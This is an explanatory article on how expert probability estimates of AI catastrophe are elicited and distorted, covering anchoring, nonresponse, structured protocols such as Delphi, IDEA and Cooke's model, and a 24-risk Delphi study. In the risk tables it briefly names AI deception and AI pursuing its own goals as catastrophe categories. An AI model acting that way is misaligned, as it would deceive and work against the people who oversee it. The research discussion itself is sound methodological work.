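| | No example events | Rare events as examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | Median 5% | No group |
| Answer as "1 in X" | No group | Median about 1 in 15 million |

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about whether the format of the numbers or the choice of examples mattered more. One reader thought the format did, because people see percentages in election forecasts, where most figures lie between 5% and 95%, and long odds in lotteries. As a result, 0.1% sounds like a low estimate of extinction risk and "one in a thousand" sounds like a high one. Another reader thought the examples mattered more, since someone who has just read about lightning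 has a very small number in mind. That reader proposed a test in which one group would see rare events as percentages and another would see common events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

The percentage scale could have pushed the graduates' answers up to 5%, but the lightning example could just as easily have pulled their answers down, so the lower figure is not necessarily their real belief. Most of the graduates probably had no number in mind until the question prompted one, and in that case neither figure measures a belief they already held.

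The important question for AI risk is whether experts would shift in the same way. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said that the size of the effect had surprised the tournament's organisers but that it was probably smaller among the participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and the superforecasters should be more used to converting between odds and percentages. One critic accepted both points but replied that an effect far smaller than a factor of 750,000 could still be large. If asking for odds cut the AI experts' median of 3% by a factor of only a thousand, the median would be about 1 in 33,000, and few people would cite it as a reason for alarm.

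Grace gives several reasons for thinking that the researchers in her surveys meant the probabilities they gave. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to give a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many other respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if all of those answers were also tiny estimates badly reported. If comparison with rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, the respondents who had thought longest about AI should have given the lowest figures, because they would already have met such comparisons. But their estimates were somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

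The first two arguments show that the 5% isn't a rounding error. They do less to rule out anchoring, because a person with no prior estimate can arrive at 5% simply by picking a small-looking number on a scale of 0 to 100. The argument from experience is further weakened because people who find the danger plausible are also the most likely to spend time thinking about it. The agreement between the extinction questions doesn't help much here either, because Grace and colleagues changed the cause, the deadline and the outcome but always asked for a percentage.

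An experiment that tested AI researchers with all four combinations of format and examples would settle most of this. The institute's employee said in 2023 that forecasters had hardly studied very low probabilities and that a project on them was under way. In 2025, someone who co-wrote the institute's report on a newer expert panel said that the panel's surveys include tests of framing and that the results would follow.

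### A share of votes is not a probability

That newer panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys repeatedly about AI. One of its first surveys described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute originally wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario "a 23% chance" and the slow one 28%.

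Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) that the experts had predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress", not how likely each scenario was. The institute reported these predicted vote shares as probabilities.

A panellist might think there is a 51% chance that AI will have transformed the world so obviously by 2030 that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance that progress will stall and nobody will. This person's probability of rapid progress is 51%, but the most likely share of the vote for "rapid" is 100%. If the probability fell by just two percentage points, to 49%, the most likely share would be zero.

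The panellist could instead average the two futures, which gives 0.51 × 100% + 0.49 × 0% = 51%. This equals the probability only because the panel in this example is unanimous and always right. Suppose, more realistically, that 85% of panellists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% would choose it after slower progress. Someone who believes that rapid progress has a 10% chance should then predict a share of 0.10 × 85% + 0.90 × 20% = 26.5%, and a predicted share of 23% corresponds to a belief of under 5%. Real panels may be more reliable, but the example shows how a vote-share question can make an unlikely scenario look several times more likely than the respondents think it is.

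One co-author of the report defended the choice of question. People in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was slow or rapid, so there will be no objective result to score, but a panel vote will provide one and let the organisers reward forecasters for accuracy. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not to describe the answer as a probability. The co-author at first defended that description too, provided the text said that the scenario was the "best match". By December 2, 2025, the institute had changed the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

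The correction could not fix the answers, because some panellists may have misunderstood the question. One forecaster on the panel had cited the result to Bouchard as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. He then admitted that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes, and he called his mistake decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. Asking first for the probability of each scenario, and separately for the vote share, would have avoided the problem. The dispute covers only one question, and most of LEAP's others concern outcomes that anyone can check.

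Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Respondents who expected less progress than that had no option that matched their view, and she suspected that the list of scenarios anchored them to fast progress. The report's author replied that they could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. AI agents now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so that part of the scenario was less ambitious than she thought. But her point about survey design still holds, because the answers to a single version of a question can't show how much its wording affected them.

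### The people who do not answer

Better question wording can't correct for nonresponse bias. Researchers who find AI risk silly may have ignored the 2023 survey's email invitation, an objection that a reader raised under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but the response rate was 15%, so this group was only about 9% of the researchers invited. The survey alone can't show what the other 85% think.

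A response rate of 15% is not unusual. Grace cites an analysis that would predict about 10% for a mailing of this size, and a comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 managed 4%. But a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample, so the indirect evidence matters more:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Some recipients may still have recognised the organisers or followed links to earlier surveys.
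- About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have left in disgust at the extinction questions.
- Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little" gave the same median of 5%.
- Of the 671 people who got a question about it, 55% put other people's worries about future AI down largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. That is hardly the response of a sample full of campaigners.

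The result for people who had barely thought about the subject is the most convincing, because it makes it unlikely that the 5% median came from people with strong concerns about AI. It doesn't rule out a milder bias, in which people without strong views were slightly more likely to reply if they were slightly more worried.

Differences in response rates between demographic groups bias the results in both directions. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee and expected less extreme outcomes, though they made up only about a tenth of invitees. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher risks, so their underrepresentation lowers the result. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but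 seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes.

A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough outside check. They approached 2,652 researchers from two of the same conferences, and 524 (20%) responded. The respondents' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the question was similar but not identical, so the difference could come from wording as well as from who replied. Both figures are far above one in a million, though both teams asked for percentages.

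Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI research attracts believers in the technology, but that wouldn't show whether survey answers are biased towards higher or lower estimates of risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the surveys may over-represent optimists about the field's potential, who might give lower estimates of danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. It attributes their lack of concern to not knowing the arguments, but the causation could equally run the other way, since people who doubt the danger have little reason to read about it.

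Self-selection is much stronger where taking part is a bigger commitment. Half of the experts in the 2022 tournament dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which extinction from AI is a common concern. Self-selection was stronger still among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and the audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. The organisers had altered the wording slightly and offered bands instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced since 2023, but the figure was probably higher mainly because worried people go to talks about AI risk.

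Non-response probably raises the estimates in the surveys of AI authors modestly, and it should affect the mean more than the median. If the person who answered 70% in the ten invented answers had been the only one to reply out of worry, removing that answer would cut the mean from 14.4% to 8.2% and leave the median at 5%.

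## How structured elicitation protocols work

A survey takes only one answer from each person, whereas in a structured protocol experts also see each other's reasons and revise their answers, or take a test of their judgement. Four protocols are in common use: Delphi, IDEA, the Sheffield framework and Cooke's classical model. They differ mainly in how they turn individual answers into a group answer.

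### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In an early study they asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The experts answered a series of questionnaires separately, and the researchers passed information between them from one round to the next.

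The modern procedure, as Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe it, has three steps:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same briefing, and each expert returns a probability with written reasons. Because they work alone, nobody can anchor on the first person to speak.
2. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where the experts agree, where they disagree and why the outliers think as they do. Anonymity reduces deference to senior colleagues, and the outliers' reasons may bring up evidence that doesn't come easily to mind.
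3. The experts revise their answers in private, so they can change their minds without losing face. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers converge.

A three-round study typically takes three to four months, which in AI is long enough for the models under discussion to go out of date. The experts may also each charge several hundred dollars an hour. Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi design for their study of 272 experts.

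### Whether agreement is evidence

Delphi answers usually converge, but critics have long argued that this proves little. In a 1974 report for RAND, which had developed the method, Harold Sackman argued that the consensus was often specious because panellists drift towards the group's answer without being persuaded. He also argued that anonymity lets them answer carelessly.

Conformity alone can bring answers much closer together, even when nobody has learned anything about the risk. In the earlier example, five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. If each of them sees the median of 5% and moves halfway towards it, the new answers are 2.55%, 3%, 5%, 7.5% and 27.5%. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest falls from 500 to about 11, and the mean falls from 13.2% to 9.1%.

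Experiments show that people move their judgements toward what they are told the group thinks. In 1971 Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant told a Delphi panel that the group had rated an item high, when it had actually rated it low. The panel then rated the item well above average. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and showed some of them other people's estimates. Those students' answers became more alike and their confidence rose, but the group did not become more accurate.

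Defenders of Delphi reply that it tends to improve accuracy on questions with known answers. In a 1999 review of the experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi panels with simple averages of individuals' separate answers. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. One plausible explanation is that the people who know most keep their answers while those who are guessing change theirs, so convergence brings the group closer to the truth.

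That reply is reasonable but limited, because many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, and some members of the group may well have known roughly the right answer. If nobody on a panel knows the answer, the people who keep their original estimates may simply be the most stubborn. Agreement about AI catastrophe is therefore weak evidence unless the panellists can say which argument or fact changed their minds.

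### IDEA and its four-step question

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), experts answer privately, as in Delphi, but the aim is not consensus. The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it.

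In the first stage, each expert investigates alone and answers four questions about every quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The extremes come first because an expert who starts with a best guess tends to anchor on it and set the limits too close to it. The word "plausible" discourages useless limits such as 0% and 100%. In the fourth question, experts choose their own confidence level because people are less overconfident this way than when asked for, say, a 90% range. The guide also recommends holding back background data until after the first round, since experts may anchor on those figures too.

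The facilitator then plots everyone's answers under code names and leads a discussion, in person or by email, about what could make the true value very high or very low. The aim is for experts to share evidence and discover where they have read the question differently. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, which removes much of the pressure to agree. An analyst averages the results with equal weights.

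Before plotting the answers, the analyst has to put the ranges on a common scale. Suppose an expert says 20 at the lowest, 70 at the highest and 40 as a best guess, with 70% confidence. IDEA stretches each side of the range by 90/70 to get a 90% range:

lower limit = 40 − (40 − 20) × 90/70 = 14.3

upper limit = 40 + (70 − 40) × 90/70 = 78.6

This method is rough, and it makes an expert whose beliefs follow a bell-shaped curve look more certain than they are. For such an expert, going from 70% to 90% requires stretching each side by a factor of about 1.59 instead of 1.29, which gives a range of 8 to 88. Hemming and colleagues defend the method as a visual aid for the discussion, and they tell experts to correct the stretched range in the second round if it doesn't match their beliefs.

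For a question about a single event, such as "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2050?", the expert's answer is already a probability. Asking how confident someone is in a probability confuses people, so IDEA drops the fourth question, about confidence, and the expert gives only a lowest, highest and best probability.

The guide recommends 10 to 20 experts. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the elicitation takes another two to six weeks for up to 20 or 30 questions. The guide advises asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, because experts tire.

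### A test of IDEA on the Great Barrier Reef

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the whole procedure on questions whose answers would be known within months. They asked participants to estimate 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, and could check the estimates for 13 of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight groups and ran the exercise by email over five weeks. Seventy-six people completed the first round and 58 completed the second.

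The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, close to the 80% that perfect calibration would produce. Of the 44 people who changed any best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. Groups gained less. When a group's average best guess moved, it moved towards the truth only about half the time.

Much of the benefit came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had confused starfish density with the percentage of coral cover, entered 60, and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. In an example from Hemming and colleagues' guide, a single outlier raised a group's average to 10.16 starfish per survey tow. After discussion the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. A discussion stage would probably have caught the misreading of the LEAP scenario question as well.

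In the reef study, the typical participant changed only 3 of 13 best guesses and 7 of 13 ranges, which is some evidence that people stuck to their first answers more than they followed the group. The researchers found no difference in the first round between the people who later dropped out and those who stayed, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from weaker judges leaving. But the study had no control group that revised its answers without feedback or discussion, so a second look at the questions might have helped just as much.

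### The Sheffield framework

Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley of the University of Sheffield developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, which differs in its final step. The experts read a shared dossier of evidence so that nobody relies only on the cases they remember best. Each expert then privately gives plausible limits for the quantity, then a median and quartiles, which divide their probability into four equal parts. Some facilitators instead ask experts to place chips in a row of bins, which is easier for people who dislike thinking in quantiles.

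The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, shows all the curves to the group and starts a discussion. The group then agrees on one curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing everyone's arguments, so the experts can still hold different opinions. The facilitator reads back some consequences of this curve ("this gives a 1-in-20 chance of more than 80") and lets the group adjust it.

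The imagined observer discourages people from defending their own first answers, and a group can weigh the quality of an argument better than any formula can. But a confident speaker can win the argument, so SHELF depends heavily on a skilled facilitator. A workshop usually takes a small group a day or two, plus the time to prepare the dossier, and covers only a few quantities.

### Cooke's classical model

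The standard forms of Delphi, IDEA and SHELF don't include a test of how well the experts judge, and reputation is a poor guide to this. In the reef study, accuracy had no important relation to years of experience or self-rated knowledge, and colleagues had not recommended the most accurate participants. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a procedure that tests the experts and weights their judgements by the results.

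An analyst first prepares seed questions, usually 10 to 15, from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not know them. Each expert gives three numbers for every seed question and every question of real interest. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the first number, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third.

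The three numbers divide the possible values into four bands. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth falls into the bands with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Call the shares in which it really fell s. As Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, sets out, the mismatch over N seed questions is

r = 2N × the sum over the four bands of s × ln(s/p)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty band counts as zero. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch of r or more by bad luck. The analyst looks it up in a standard statistical table, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means that the expert's stated probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

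Calibration alone would reward people who give enormous ranges, so the second score measures how much an expert narrows things down. The comparison is with a background distribution, which in the simplest case spreads probability evenly over a range. That range covers every number the experts gave for the question, and the true answer if it is known, plus a margin that is usually 10% at each end. If b is the share of the background range that lies in each band, the information score for one question is

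information = the sum over the four bands of p × ln(p/b)

Statisticians call this quantity relative entropy. It is zero for an expert who spreads probability just as evenly as the background, and it rises as the expert concentrates it. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the expert's 90% range. The analyst averages the score over the questions and calculates

weight = calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off

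The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose group answer scores best on the seed questions. With a cut-off, experts can get their best expected score in the long run only by stating what they actually believe.

### Two experts and ten seed questions

Suppose Ana and Ben answer ten seed questions, and the truth falls into their bands as follows:

| | Below the 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% point |
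|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Ana's shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Her sum is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0444, so r = 20 × 0.0444 = 0.89. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83% of the time, so her score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. Half the answers fell outside Ben's 90% ranges. His sum is 0.531, which gives r = 10.6 and a score of 0.014.

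One of the seed questions is how many security flaws a software company will fix next month. Ana's three numbers are 10, 20 and 60, Ben's are 15, 18 and 24, and the true answer is 22. These all lie between 10 and 60, so the background range, including the margins, is 5 to 65. Ana's bands are 5, 10, 40 and 5 wide, which gives her an information score of 0.22. Ben's are 10, 3, 6 and 41 wide, which gives him a score of 1.47. For simplicity, we assume that the other nine questions give the same information scores.

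| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight with no cut-off | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 90% | 100% |
| Ben | 0.014 | 1.47 | 0.021 | 10% | 0% |

Ben is almost seven times as informative as Ana but gets little or no weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. The analyst then uses these weights to average the two experts' full distributions on the questions of real interest.

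With only ten questions, a single miss can change the calibration score sharply. In the reef data, which had 13 questions, one extra answer outside the range made the difference between the top possible score of 0.93 and a score of 0.53 (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*).

| Protocol | How the group gets one answer | Usual number of experts | Time |
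|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Median or mean of the last round | From about ten to several hundred | Three to four months for three rounds |
| IDEA | Equal-weight average of the second round | 10 to 20 | Two weeks to four months to prepare, two to six weeks to run |
| SHELF | The experts agree on one distribution | A small group | A day or two in a workshop, plus preparation |
| Classical model | Average weighted by test scores | Mostly 4 to 20 | An interview with each expert, plus the search for seed questions |

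### Whether the weights help

Most experts do badly on Cooke's test. Of 530 experts in 49 studies since 2006, only 140 had calibration scores above 0.05. The questions came from their own fields, which included volcanoes, air traffic control and hospital infections. But most panels had one or two people who passed, and the method works by finding them.

An analyst can test the weights fairly only on questions that weren't used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights in 33 studies using 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the group's answers on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert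 forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

Cooke invented the method, so independent tests of it matter. Robert Clemen found that performance weights outperformed equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant difference between the two in 40 studies. Both analyses removed one seed question at a time and predicted its answer from the rest, which Cooke argues is biased against performance weights.

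Cooke illustrates his objection with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80%, and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve the same weight, and their combined forecast is 50% for each side. If an analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for tails falls to 32%. The analyst then scores that forecast against the removed tail, so the group is penalised for a change the analyst made. Cooke's objection is correct. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues also found in favour of performance weights when they tested them on 62 studies, leaving out sets of questions of every size.

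On questions that were not used to set the weights, the average calibration score was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Performance weights still did better overall because they produced much narrower ranges, with about twice the information score. Narrower ranges are worth some loss of calibration to someone who needs a usable estimate of fish stocks, but someone who worries mainly about the worst case might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

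The averaging method also matters. IDEA usually averages the experts' lower limits and their upper limits separately. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two full distributions instead spreads the probability over both ranges. When Hemming and colleagues rescaled the reef answers to 90% ranges, the averaged limits contained the truth 77% of the time in the typical group, compared with 85% for averaged distributions. For AI risk, where experts' ranges may hardly overlap, averaging the limits would hide the disagreement that policymakers most need to see.

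### Nuclear reactors and ice sheets

Structured elicitation can involve a lot of work. The American nuclear regulator's NUREG-1150 study, published in 1990, estimated the risk of severe accidents at five power plants. According to Lorenz and Fritz, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. The organisers trained the experts in probability, let them discuss the evidence, interviewed them separately and averaged their answers with equal weights.

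Severe reactor accidents are too rare to check the final risk figures against, so the study is better evidence that the method is practicable than that it is accurate. Some components of those figures are easier to test. A later European and American study of how radioactive material spreads through the air had 23 seed questions, based on existing measurements of how harmless tracer gases disperse.

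Forecasting ice-sheet loss is closer to the AI problem, since experts have to look many decades ahead and fear an abrupt change that existing models capture badly. Researchers have run two panels with Cooke's method, one in 2012 with 10 experts and 11 seed questions, and one in 2018 with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. The 2018 panel's 90% range for sea-level rise by 2100 extended above two metres if emissions stay high. Two metres was over twice the upper figure in the previous IPCC report, so a structured procedure doesn't necessarily produce a cautious middle estimate.

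The 2012 panel also shows that weights based on seed questions may not improve answers to other questions. On the seed questions, which set the weights, the performance-weighted answer scored 0.62 and the equal-weighted answer 0.25. In Colson and Cooke's test on held-out questions, performance weights scored about 12% worse than equal weights. The held-out questions also had known answers, and were much more similar to the seed questions than a question about sea level in 2100 is.

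### Seed questions for an AI catastrophe

A good seed question draws on the same knowledge as the target question, takes the same form, and is neither obvious nor impossible. Ideally it concerns the future, so nobody can look up the answer, but it has to resolve soon enough to be useful. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions that would resolve within three to six months even for the Great Barrier Reef, which has many monitoring programmes.

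Near-term seed questions about AI are fairly easy to write. An organiser could ask what score the best model will reach on a hacking benchmark by June, how many software flaws AI tools will find this year, or how long companies will take to fix them. But the target question might be the chance that an AI-assisted attack kills a million people by 2050, and skill at the near-term questions may not carry over to it. Hemming and colleagues note that nobody knows how far seed questions can be from the target before they stop predicting who will answer it well.

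If a test has ten seed questions, the true answer should fall above a well-calibrated expert's 95th percentile about once in every two tests. That is barely enough to check whether outcomes the expert gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, and it gives no information about the much smaller probabilities that often matter for catastrophes.

Breaking the catastrophe into steps, as Murray and colleagues do for cyberattacks using IDEA, brings some questions closer to things that organisers can check. An organiser could test a cybersecurity expert on the success rates of recent attacks, then ask about attacks that use a slightly better model. The later steps, such as whether a blackout would cause mass deaths, have far fewer usable seed questions. For those steps, it seems safer to use seed questions only to screen out people like Ben, who are badly overconfident even about next month, and to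 weight everyone else equally.

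## A Delphi panel of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

To choose between defending against bioweapons and defending against propaganda, a government needs estimates of separate risks rather than someone's overall p(doom). In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues divided the dangers of AI into 24 categories and asked 272 people who work on AI risk how severe the harm from each was likely to be by 2030. The main finding, published in June 2026, was that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

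That sounds dreadful, and it may be. But a good deal depends on what counted as a catastrophe.

### Who took part

The researchers, from MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited experts by emailing people from their own database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a public form for people to nominate themselves, and approaching others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two channels, where they invited 826 people and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants, 40% of the panel, came through the last two channels, for which a response rate can't be calculated.

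Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Among those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies, so the panel is poor evidence of what people at those companies think.

Participants chose their own areas of expertise and rated severity only in those. The lack of transparency in AI systems was rated by 163 people, weapons and cyberattacks by 84, and environmental harm by 34. Participants judged their own expertise generously. The counts Saeri and colleagues give for each area add up to 2,296, so the average participant claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks.

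The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers, other people's anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. An AI model wrote at least some of the summaries. The researchers pre-filled each person's previous answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave an answer unchanged.

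Saeri and colleagues report no figures for how much the severity answers changed between rounds. The published comments suggest that only some participants changed theirs. One changed their scores for competition between developers after reading what others had written, while another wrote that they stood by their earlier estimates for overreliance. The researchers set no test of consensus for severity, and they acknowledge that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. The study is therefore better evidence of the panel's average opinion than of agreement among its members.

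### How the experts rated severity

For each risk, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, the question was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years. An expert who put 20 points on the top level estimated a 20% chance of a catastrophe.

The experts did this under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Both answers are therefore forecasts conditional on a scenario, not estimates of what will actually happen.

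The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment and privacy. Three of them show how it worked:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
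| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

### What they answered

These are the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic):

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
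|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" means people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause harm through misuse, an accident or an AI system having the wrong goals.

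The intervals show how much the average might change with a different draw of similar experts, not how uncertain the catastrophe is. They are still wide enough to make the order of the top few risks nearly meaningless, and the interval for false information extends below 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line, so the exact count of 18 is not very important.

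The percentages are also means, so a few very worried experts could have raised them a lot. For example, eight answers of 7% and two of 80% would average 21.6%, almost exactly the figure for dangerous capabilities.

A risk can rank high on average severity without being especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose an expert divides 100 points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, giving one risk 5, 10, 40, 25 and 20 points and another 0, 5, 50, 35 and 10. The first risk scores 3.45 and the second 3.50, although the second is half as likely to be catastrophic. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) confused the two measures and presented the five risks in the table as the most likely catastrophes. The panel gave at least three other risks a higher probability of catastrophe than false information: governance failure at about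 14%, AI pursuing its own goals at about 17% and, according to the trade publication PPC Land, environmental harm at 17%.

The researchers also asked all 272 participants to pick the three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%), and the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk got only about twice that. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity but not for concern. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity.

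Part of the difference probably comes from who was answering, since everyone voted on every risk, including those they knew little about. The question was also different. People can reasonably be concerned about overreliance because they expect it to do moderate harm to very many people, without thinking it will kill a million of them. A government deciding what to prepare for should look at the severity ratings, while a school or a bank might learn more from the concerns.

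The panel agreed much more about who would suffer and who should act. For each risk, participants rated the vulnerability of seven groups, such as developers, users and regulators, on a five-point scale. Consensus meant that at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most were exactly on it. Ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" reached consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% for those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". However, participants interpreted responsibility differently. One objected that calling regulators responsible for AI risks is like calling judges responsible for crimes.

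### What counted as a catastrophe

Axios reported a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". But the study's definition also covered outcomes in which nobody dies.

The thresholds for different kinds of harm are far from equivalent. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths values a life at $100,000, whereas American regulators use more than $10 million. The example given for catastrophic infrastructure failure, "multiple countries without power", arguably describes the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. By contrast, Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. They also concede that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture. The 21.0% for weapons and the 18.0% for power centralisation could easily refer to very different kinds of event.

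The financial scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which stop at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion. The researchers originally started the top level at $10 billion, but raised it after six experts tested the survey and found that too low, because some AI-related risks may already cost more than that each year. They left the gap because a sixth level would have made the survey more tiring. One participant asked which category to choose for a loss between the two figures. Someone who was fairly sure of a $50 billion loss could have put most of their points on either level.

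A bigger problem, I would argue on the experts' behalf, is hidden in their comments.

The wording leaves open whether a catastrophe is a single event or five years of accumulated harm. In comments on scams and cyberattacks, at least one participant used a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year ($100 billion divided by five) and judged that AI-assisted crime had already passed it. That reading is plausible, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cites nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025 alone, though AI accounts for only part of that. Other participants clearly had a sudden disaster in mind, such as an AI system creating a virus that escapes from a laboratory, so the averages combine estimates based on both readings.

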